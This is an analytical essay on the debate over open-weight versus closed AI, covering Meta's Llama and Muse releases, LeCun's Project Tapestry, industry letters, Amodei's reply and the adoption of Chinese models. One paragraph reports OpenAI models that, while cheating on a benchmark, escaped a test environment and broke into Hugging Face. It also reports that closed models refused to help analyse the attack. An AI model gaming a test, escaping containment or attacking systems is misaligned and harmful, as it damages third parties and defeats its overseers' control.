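# The case for open-weight AI against a closed American lead

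## Zuckerberg's 2024 letter and how its predictions fared

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model, run it on their own computers and alter it. Most of the strongest American models are closed, which means that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep them on servers they control and sell access. Since 2023 a loose group of executives, researchers and officials has argued that powerful AI should be free to download, and that leaving it with a few American companies gives those companies too much power. The group's best-known members are Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. LeCun objects to any country or company controlling AI, while Zuckerberg has mostly presented openness as the way for the United States to stay ahead.

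Zuckerberg made his case in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, then the newest of its Llama language models. The letter contains forecasts, one of them with a date, and more than two years have passed since it was published.

### What is in the file

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software splits the user's text into pieces, turns the pieces into numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them over trillions of words until the predictions are good. Nearly everything the model can do is stored in the weights; the code that runs the calculation is short by comparison. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810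 gigabytes, which fits on a large portable drive but not in an ordinary computer's memory.

The developer of a closed model keeps this file. Users send text to the developer's servers, through an app or a programming interface (API), and get text back on the developer's terms. Someone who holds the file can run the model without data leaving the building, train it further on their own material (fine-tuning), keep the same version for years, and move it between cloud providers. The developer cannot switch the model off, but it can stop making new ones, and the holder still has to find hardware to run it.

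When Zuckerberg writes "open source", he means open weights. Open-source AI in the strict sense requires more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that let anyone use the result for any purpose. Llama does not meet this definition. One reader, commenting under LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), compared weights to the machine code a computer executes and training data to the source code, which would mean that Meta released the program without its source. LWN itself called Llama's claim to be open source "debatable at best", though it considered Llama more open than many alternatives.

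### The argument of the letter

Zuckerberg's main analogy is Linux. Large computer companies once built their own closed versions of the Unix operating system. Linux began as the cheap alternative that anyone could modify, and over time it became more advanced and more secure than the closed versions. He expected AI to develop the same way. Llama 2 had trailed the leaders in 2023, Llama 3 was competitive with them in 2024, and from 2025 he expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry.

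One weakness of the analogy with Linux is that nobody outside Meta could send fixes back into Llama. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can submit the fix, and everyone's next copy may include it. Developers fine-tuned Llama and built tools around it, but each new generation came from a training run that Meta planned and paid for, so the supply of new models depended on Meta continuing to want to provide them.

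Zuckerberg argued that open models gave developers independence from vendors. He reported hearing from companies and governments that they did not want to rely on a supplier who could change a model, alter the terms of use or stop serving them. They also wanted to keep sensitive data in-house and spend less. He estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost roughly half as much as running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

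Zuckerberg was frank about what Meta stood to gain. He described Apple's limits on what Meta could build for the iPhone as a formative experience, and he did not want to depend on a rival's closed platform again. Meta also did not sell access to its models, so it gave up little revenue by releasing them for free. Pigman (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*, reported doubters' less flattering view that Meta had come late to the field and wanted to break it open with a free product. The two accounts are compatible. In both, openness was a strategy that suited Meta's position in 2024, which leaves open whether Meta would keep to it when that position changes.

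On safety, Zuckerberg thought open models would reduce accidental harm because outsiders can inspect them. His argument about deliberate misuse rests on a balance of power. He reasoned that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check small bad actors. Meta already caught abusers on its social networks this way. The argument holds only where defence improves with computing power about as fast as attack does. Another LWN commenter denied that defence keeps pace, arguing that attack is much easier than defence with biological or nuclear weapons, so sufficiently powerful AI should not be open. Zuckerberg's only evidence on this point was Meta's experience with social networks, where the worst outcome is usually much milder.

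### China, Europe and who is supposed to lead

The balance-of-power argument does not help against a state with vast resources, so Zuckerberg treated China separately. Some Americans wanted to close models to keep them out of Chinese hands. He thought this would fail because a model fits on a thumb drive, America's adversaries are good at espionage, and most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop them. He expected closed models to leave the leading systems with a few big companies and China, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. He also thought closed development would make it more likely that the United States would not lead at all. He wanted an open ecosystem instead, with leading American companies working closely with their government and its allies to win a "sustainable first-mover advantage".

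That phrase matters for readers outside the United States. Zuckerberg promised other countries a copy of the model, which has some value, but he didn't promise them equal standing. His safety argument implies unequal standing, because if everyone has the same model, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, and in 2024 that was the United States.

Zuckerberg's claim that closed models would be stolen has some support. In March 2023, the weights of the first LLaMA were circulating online within about a week of Meta releasing them only to approved researchers. But companies can improve their security, and a thief gets a model later and at more risk than someone who downloads it, so the threat of theft doesn't show that closing models would achieve nothing.

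Pigman reported that opponents in Washington were already insisting that countries like China could weaponise Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from three Chinese institutions had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-weight Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It added that a single outdated model was irrelevant next to the sums China was investing in AI. Days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors.

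Both sides can cite this episode. Meta's policy banned military use but had no effect, because a licence binds only people whom a court can reach. However, ChatBIT was a small experiment, trained on about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount by the field's standards, and Reuters did not establish that the army had used it. The episode shows that openly released models reach a rival's military researchers, but it provides little evidence of how much the models helped them.

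In August 2024 Zuckerberg shifted his emphasis from American leadership to European opportunity in an article for *The Economist*, written with Daniel Ek, the chief executive of the Swedish streaming company Spotify. They recommended open models as a route to independence that would let European companies build on the best technology without power collecting in a few large firms. Europe has more open-source developers than America, they wrote, but its fragmented and inconsistent regulation stood in the way. Regulators had told Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and they announced that Meta in turn would not release its coming multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) in Europe.

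### What the licence allowed

Meta carried out that warning through the licence. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it granted no rights in the multimodal models to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there. They could use finished products that contained the models but could not lawfully build with the models themselves. Every Llama 4 model was multimodal, so in April 2025 the exclusion covered the whole generation. This complicates the letter's promise about vendors, because Meta could deny a European company the successor to Llama 3.1 even though nobody could take away the copy it already had.

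Other conditions applied everywhere. A company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, a requirement that affected only Meta's largest rivals. Developers had to display "Built with Llama" and follow the acceptable use policy. Before Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, they could not use Llama's output to improve other language models. Meta then allowed distillation (training one model on another's output) as long as the new model's name began with "Llama".

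### The forecast for Llama

Llama did not become the most advanced model in 2025 or afterwards. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. An experimental version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. The downloadable version later placed 32nd. Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark tests. A Meta executive denied it at the time, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). Meta had also previewed a far larger model, Behemoth, but did not release it.

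Zuckerberg then rebuilt Meta's whole AI effort. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, whose co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer, and offered new researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At the end of July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every area, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, compared this with the 2024 letter and noted that Zuckerberg had left himself room to change his position. He had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe.

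The first model from the new group, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without weights. Bloomberg, in *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), called this a pivot from the earlier strategy. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models too, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). These are Meta's main language models since the letter:

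| Date | Model | Weights to download? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Yes |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | Yes, but no EU licence for multimodal models |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.3 | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Yes, but no EU licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | No |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Not at launch |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes |
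| By late August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | No |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes, with commercial limits |

Meta has not released a new Llama model since Llama 4, which was still the newest one in the menu on the page for Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. In August 2026, Bloomberg's reporter wrote in an article that Jewish World Review reposted that Llama seemed to be heading for retirement and that Meta was now prioritizing proprietary models it could charge for. One premise of Zuckerberg's letter was that openness cost Meta little because it did not sell access to models. That premise no longer holds, because Meta now sells access. Safety may also have influenced Zuckerberg, but the commercial change would be enough to explain the retreat from openness.

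Meta's retreat was only partial. On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, and Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model of 30 billion weights that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as distilled from Muse. Its Apache 2.0 licence is a standard open-source one with none of Llama's restrictions. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched closed five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). The essay kept the 2024 letter's concern with American primacy, warning against "any policy that slows American model releases — even by a month" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026) that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of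 open AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models, even fully open ones.

In October, Meta released a closed model and an open one within three days of each other. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, which are available through its API. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported that the company wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Meta then announced the open model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It has 816 billion weights, and Meta says it runs on two high-end desktop Macs with a combined terabyte of memory.

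Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that on traditional benchmarks Muse Wonder trailed only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and was level with OpenAI's and Google's flagships at the time. He judged Muse Spark Open easily the best American open model, but behind Chinese open models released in July and August. Meta thus got close to the top, but at least a year later than Zuckerberg had forecast and with a model nobody can download.

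Lambert also found that the new licence keeps nearly every restriction he had criticised in earlier ones. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement before they build the model into a product, a far lower threshold than Llama's 700 million users. Products must carry the words "Built with Muse". The terms also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on that output. He expects many to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

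### The forecast for developers

Zuckerberg also predicted that Llama 3.1 would be the turning point after which "most developers begin to primarily use open source". The available figures do not support this prediction. They measure different things, but both put open models well below half of use. Menlo Ventures, which is not a neutral source because it has invested in Anthropic, put open models at 13 per cent of companies' AI workloads in mid-2025, down from 19 per cent six months earlier. At OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, open-weight models accounted for roughly a third of traffic in late 2025. That share is probably higher than among developers generally, because OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models.

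Both are also about a year old, and demand has grown since. Lambert says that companies hosting open models are expanding fast and that a market is forming around fine-tuning them. He attributes the acceleration to the rapid improvement of Chinese models, which for most Western developers began with DeepSeek in January 2025. By his count, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model.

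## The argument against concentrated control and the replies to it

LeCun defends open models for a different reason from Zuckerberg's. He fears that a few companies will come to filter most of what people read and hear. In October 2023 he wrote on X that if regulators stamped out open-source AI, companies "from the West Coast of the US and China" would control people's entire digital diet. He made the case to the UN Security Council in December 2024 and again at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026, after he had left Meta. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he gave two reasons for leaving: Meta turned in 2025 to catching up on language models, which he doubts will lead to human-level intelligence, and the industrial uses he sees for his own research did not suit a consumer company.

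### From assistants to an open platform

Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, published a transcript of the June speech. LeCun's argument in it comes down to five premises:

1. AI assistants will mediate most of the information people receive. Many people already ask an assistant instead of going to a primary source, and LeCun expects them to wear assistants that see and hear what they do.
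2. Every model is biased: "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system."
3. If a handful of companies in the United States and China supply the assistants, their biases will shape what everyone sees, at a cost to languages, cultures and democracy.
4. Most countries lack the money, computing power or talent to build a frontier model alone. The national models that exist are "good, they're not great".
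5. People will use whichever system is best, so a merely good national model will not hold them.

LeCun concludes that "the only way" to keep a wide choice of assistants is a shared open platform, which anyone can fine-tune for their own language and values. He compares that choice to a varied press, a comparison he had also made in a conversation recorded in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

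All five premises are at least partly empirical. The forecast about assistants is the easiest to check, because researchers can use surveys and usage logs to see where people go for news or health advice. Bias is partly a matter of definition, because every answer leaves something out and no one could prove by measurement that an answer is neutral. But researchers can ask American, Chinese and European models the same contested questions in several languages and compare the answers. If the answers barely differ, adding more developers would not add much variety.

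It is harder to show that biased assistants lead to a narrower culture. That would take studies that assign people to different assistants and follow their opinions for months, and LeCun cited none in his speech. A closed company can also sell many different assistants built on one model, though it still decides which ones to allow. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, illustrates that kind of power with an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested.

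The premise about cost looks sound for now, since Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. It would no longer hold if a national model matched the leaders on a much smaller budget.

### Project Tapestry

LeCun proposes sharing the cost. In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry with LeCun as its chief science adviser. He told the UN that he had earlier tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, but that it "didn't quite fly".

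Each partner starts with the same base model and trains its copy on data that it keeps, such as a national archive or records it cannot legally export. The partner sends back the changes to the weights, which LeCun calls parameter vectors (long lists of numbers), but never the documents themselves. A central team reviews the changes, merges them into the base and sends out the improved version. The simplest way to merge is to average. If training in India moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.56 and training in Australia moves the same weight to 0.52, the merged value is 0.54. The team repeats this calculation for billions of other weights. Partners can also fine-tune the base into models they own outright.

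The design responds to a weakness of Llama, whose users depended on Meta to keep making new versions. In AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic calls the principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should join and then lose everything because someone else changed strategy. A partner that fell out with the others would keep its last copy of the model but still need collaborators to produce the next version. Keeping documents at home does not fully protect them. Dean Wampler of IBM, who works on the design, warned in AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* that a model can memorise private data, which would then travel with the weights.

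Tapestry has so far produced experiments but no base model. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes the first results, from 1 September. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, and local training continued when a partner dropped off the network. With total training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. If that pattern persists, the countries the project is most meant to help, those with weak hardware, will have little influence on the shared model.

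LeCun's argument depends on local versions of a shared base model differing in substance. He predicted in 2025 that two or three foundation models would dominate, one or two of them open, which would give many assistants the same starting point. In one early experiment, further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. This doesn't show that the problem is insoluble, and the project is working on it.

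The roadmap schedules a small first base model for the end of 2026. A frontier-scale attempt would follow in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the partners find enough computing power, data and money. LeCun told the UN that a worldwide collaboration could surpass the proprietary systems. Nothing Tapestry has done yet tests that claim, and the AI Alliance itself holds that there is no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance.

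### The industry letter of July 2026

The most widely signed defence of open weights, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has a national aim. It is dated 24 July and was written while the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

The signatories argue that the United States will lead by spreading AI through its factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and that having the best model matters less. Open weights let start-ups and universities build without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition lowers costs, and customers gain the independence from vendors that Zuckerberg had also promised. They defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that unlawful extraction from closed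 models calls for targeted remedies. They want Washington to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

Open-weight advocates concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of a released model and modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure with faults that outsiders cannot detect.

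LeCun could accept most of this except the purpose. The letter's "sovereignty" is American, whereas he said in a statement for the AI Alliance that "no single company or country" should determine who can build on AI. When an interviewer asked in 2025 about Chinese developers using Llama, he answered that 12 of the 13 people who built the first version were in Paris, and called it a French model. Foreign companies still signed the letter, including Mistral of France, SAP and Siemens of Germany, and Nokia of Finland. Presumably they value cheap, adaptable models whichever country leads.

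Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that buyers of those chips will matter more to Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. Replit builds its coding product on other companies' models, so it gains from cheaper ones. Its president told Forlini that he welcomed the price pressure from China.

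OpenAI and Google are harder to explain this way. Both sell mostly closed models, yet they added their names over the weekend after publication, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Forlini suggests that OpenAI, having just had to work closely with officials before releasing a model, may have feared a government that decides which models companies can offer. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the number of signatories is little evidence of the arguments' strength.

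### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without addressing either of the dangers that worry him.

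He worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to the army and the security services.

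His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier here than closed ones, wherever they come from, because safeguards are hard to apply and nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing these models, so a ban aimed at those businesses would not stop the people who are.

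Amodei proposes three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling. More computing power yields more capable models in a fairly predictable way, and China makes few advanced chips, so he argues that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it, and so partly undoes the chip controls.
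- **Mandatory safety testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons at least, out of self-interest.

He agreed with much of the industry letter, including its claims about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

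Amodei's position falls far short of a ban on open models, but it would favor closed ones. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can restrict who uses it, watch for abuse and tighten the controls later. The developer of an open model has to fix the problem in the weights or withhold them. Amodei mentions research on training methods that might make such fixes possible. Until those methods work, mandatory testing could stop the release of particular open models, probably the best ones. Chip controls and action on distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whatever his motives.

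Amodei's post does not discuss the dependence of other countries on American suppliers, which is half of LeCun's complaint.

### Bioweapons and cyberattacks

LeCun thinks people have greatly overstated the dangers of misuse. He has compared limiting access to banning the printing press in the fifteenth century. When Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June, he said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). The comparison with printing suits a model that only supplies information, but it is less apt for one that can do things a book cannot, such as break into a computer.

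LeCun told the UN meeting that a recipe for a biological weapon is relatively easy to get, but that "building a bioweapon is incredibly complicated", particularly for someone who wants to survive it. Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, and that developing a defence would take years even if it went as well as the American Covid vaccine programme. So they disagree about how much a model can help with practical laboratory work. Trials could measure this by giving novices harmless tasks of similar difficulty, with and without a model. A reassuring result would hold only for the models tested, and someone could later fine-tune released weights to help more with such work.

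On cyberattacks, LeCun answers that a system that finds weaknesses can also help its owner repair them. That works for organisations with the staff to make repairs quickly, but many hospitals and small firms lack such staff, and an attacker needs only one gap. LeCun also worries less than Amodei partly because he believes that language models are not very smart. But he makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that exception largely covers finding flaws in software.

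Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so its staff used open models on their own machines. The attack happened even though the weights were private, and open models helped Hugging Face investigate it. But OpenAI could still correct or shut off the models responsible, which nobody could do if copies were in circulation. Better evidence would come from tracking whether, after each major open release, attacks increase faster than defenders fix the flaws.

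The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists wider access and less concentrated markets among the benefits of open weights, but does not treat them as enough to decide whether a developer should release a specific model. That suggests a compromise in which most models are open and a few dangerous ones are not. This compromise is awkward for LeCun because of his fifth premise. If people will only use the best system, an open platform has to reach the frontier to serve its purpose, and Amodei expects the danger to be at the frontier.

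### Do open weights disperse power?

LeCun and the industry letter both assume that spreading the weights spreads power. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker disputed this in their August 2023 paper "Open (For Business)". Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) quotes their conclusion that even complete openness cannot by itself guarantee that AI is democratically accessible or that newcomers can really compete. The computing power needed to train models and run them at scale is scarce, expensive and controlled by a few corporations. Good training data takes costly labour to prepare. The largest firms also own the clouds and platforms through which AI reaches customers, so they can profit from outsiders' unpaid work on open models.

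*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a developer that publishes weights but keeps the data and computing power has shared an artefact "without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". LeCun makes a similar point on Tapestry's website: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." The case for Tapestry depends on open weights not being enough.

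Open weights can still be useful even if this critique is right. A hospital can benefit from holding a model even if it has no part in training the next one. But anyone who wanted to serve millions of people would need a data centre, and most of its chips would come from Nvidia.

Distribution is the biggest gap in LeCun's argument. He wants variety in what people see, which depends on people using different assistants as well as on someone building them. A government could fine-tune an excellent assistant in its national language and still lose users to the one that comes with every phone. Price and availability alone had not moved most users to open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy.

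Critics of concentration mostly want to keep openness and add other measures to it. Open Future accepts that openness alone will not democratise AI but insists that any alternative must be open. It recommends public computing power and shared data under common rules. The AI Now Institute adds stronger antitrust enforcement. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls for public institutions that run models as well as release them. Konwinski, who takes the misuse risks seriously, wants a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, though he expects its budget to stay below those of the largest companies.

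These proposals also weaken LeCun's claim that an open platform is the only way to keep assistants diverse. Governments could require phone makers to offer a choice of assistant, or require closed providers to let users change a model's defaults. Neither measure would protect a country if a foreign government cut off its access, and open weights have their clearest advantage in that case. If open weights spread power more widely, more organizations should train new base models and more should supply the assistants people use. Widder, West and Whittaker would be right to doubt that open weights have this effect if downloads multiplied while both groups stayed small.

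## What the spread and testing of Chinese open models show

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released the weights of R1 under a licence that let anyone use, alter or distil the model. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On mathematics and coding tests it roughly matched o1, a closed model that OpenAI had launched a few months earlier. Many Chinese labs had started by building on Llama, and few investors expected one of them to get this close this soon. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that the chip maker Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history.

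LeCun wrote that DeepSeek's release showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, and that people who took it as a sign of China overtaking the United States were misreading it. He said DeepSeek had benefited from open work, including Llama. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy, though he said that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't their top priority. Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months old, at a cost roughly in line with the usual downward trend. He thought this made chip controls more important, because the number of chips China could get would decide whether it reached the frontier.

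The Trump administration sided partly with LeCun. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it wrote that the leading open models should be American because open models could become global standards, which gave them geostrategic value. Two weeks later OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) sets a download target for each model size, based on the downloads that popular models of that size usually get. The larger gpt-oss model and one of Nvidia's models reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets. Developers were evidently willing to use American open models when good ones existed.

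### Downloads, visits and tokens

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, uses Hugging Face's download logs. It counts at most one download per user per day and ignores models with fewer than 200 downloads. It counts each model only in its first year, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. By this count, China's share of downloads narrowly passed that of the United States for the first time in the year to August 2025. More than half of the downloads went to models uploaded by unaffiliated users and online groups, many of whom repackage Chinese or American models for smaller computers, so the national shares understate both countries' reach.

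Lambert and Brand tracked a narrower set, about 1,500 language models, and found a much wider Chinese lead by March 2026. Most of that lead comes from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 942 million downloads. In February 2026, 70 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on a Chinese model. But about three quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which can run on an ordinary laptop. Six small Qwen models drew as many downloads that month as all the models from six rival developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. China's lead in downloads is therefore mainly in small models, which don't compete with frontier models.

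*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, uses estimates of monthly web visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services. Visits to the Chinese services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, which raised their share of the world total from 3 to 13 per cent. By August the share had dropped to about 6 per cent. It rose most in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America. It went from 5 to 35 per cent in Yemen and from 0.4 to 4.4 per cent in the United States.

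Wang and Siler-Evans considered prices, languages and diplomacy as explanations, but none fitted well. Chinese models cost developers a quarter to a sixth as much as American ones, but nearly all ordinary users are on free versions, so the price difference doesn't affect them. Wang and Siler-Evans think Chinese models were probably not good enough before R1.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Chinese | American |
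|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Downloads of models under a year old | Year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Wang and Siler-Evans | Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | About 6% | About 93% |

Newer counts favour China more strongly, though none uses the same method as an earlier count. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models at 41 per cent of the past year's downloads. In August it counted 3 billion downloads of Qwen over six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. The Qwen figure is about three times the rate Lambert and Brand recorded in February, so the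 counting rules probably differ.

The change at OpenRouter is harder to dismiss. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the service handled 210 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models process, in the week to 22 November. Six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion and three American ones for 19 trillion. A year earlier, the top nine included one Chinese model. Yicai does not separate open models from closed ones, but DeepSeek alone had well over a third of the traffic. Zuckerberg's forecast that most developers would turn to open models looks much better than it did in 2025, at least among OpenRouter's customers, though the models they have turned to are Chinese.

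None of these figures measures autonomy. A download shows only that someone, or some program, fetched a file. The file may never run, or one copy may serve a whole bank for years. Whoever has it can keep it, which is the kind of independence that open-weight advocates promise, but download counts do not show who has the hardware and staff to use it. A visit to DeepSeek's website does show a person using the model, but on DeepSeek's servers and terms. The surge RAND reported in Yemen is therefore in hosted access, and the people behind it depend on a foreign company just as ChatGPT's users do. Token counts are ambiguous because an American company can host Chinese weights. To measure dependence, researchers would have to ask organisations where their models run and how long switching would take.

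### Why Chinese developers give models away

R1 led other Chinese companies to release open models. Baidu went from publishing nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 to publishing more than 100 models in 2025, and Hugging Face reports that MiniMax also switched from closed to open release. Open weights suit a company that foreigners don't trust with their data, because a German manufacturer, for example, can run the model without sending anything to China. They also suit a company short of chips, because the models can run in other people's data centres. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights attract users, and their use leads to improvements that attract more.

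The Chinese state has its own reasons for supporting open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help the developers bear heavy losses. The committees think users are now starting to pay, as some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Meta did something similar with Llama and Muse.

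American politicians want much the same for their own side. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Cotton's office wrote that foreign customers should build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". Governments elsewhere have reason to believe what each country says about the other's aims.

### How far behind the open models are

The best open models of late 2026 are mostly Chinese, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI and GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models needed to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's new open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four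 months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

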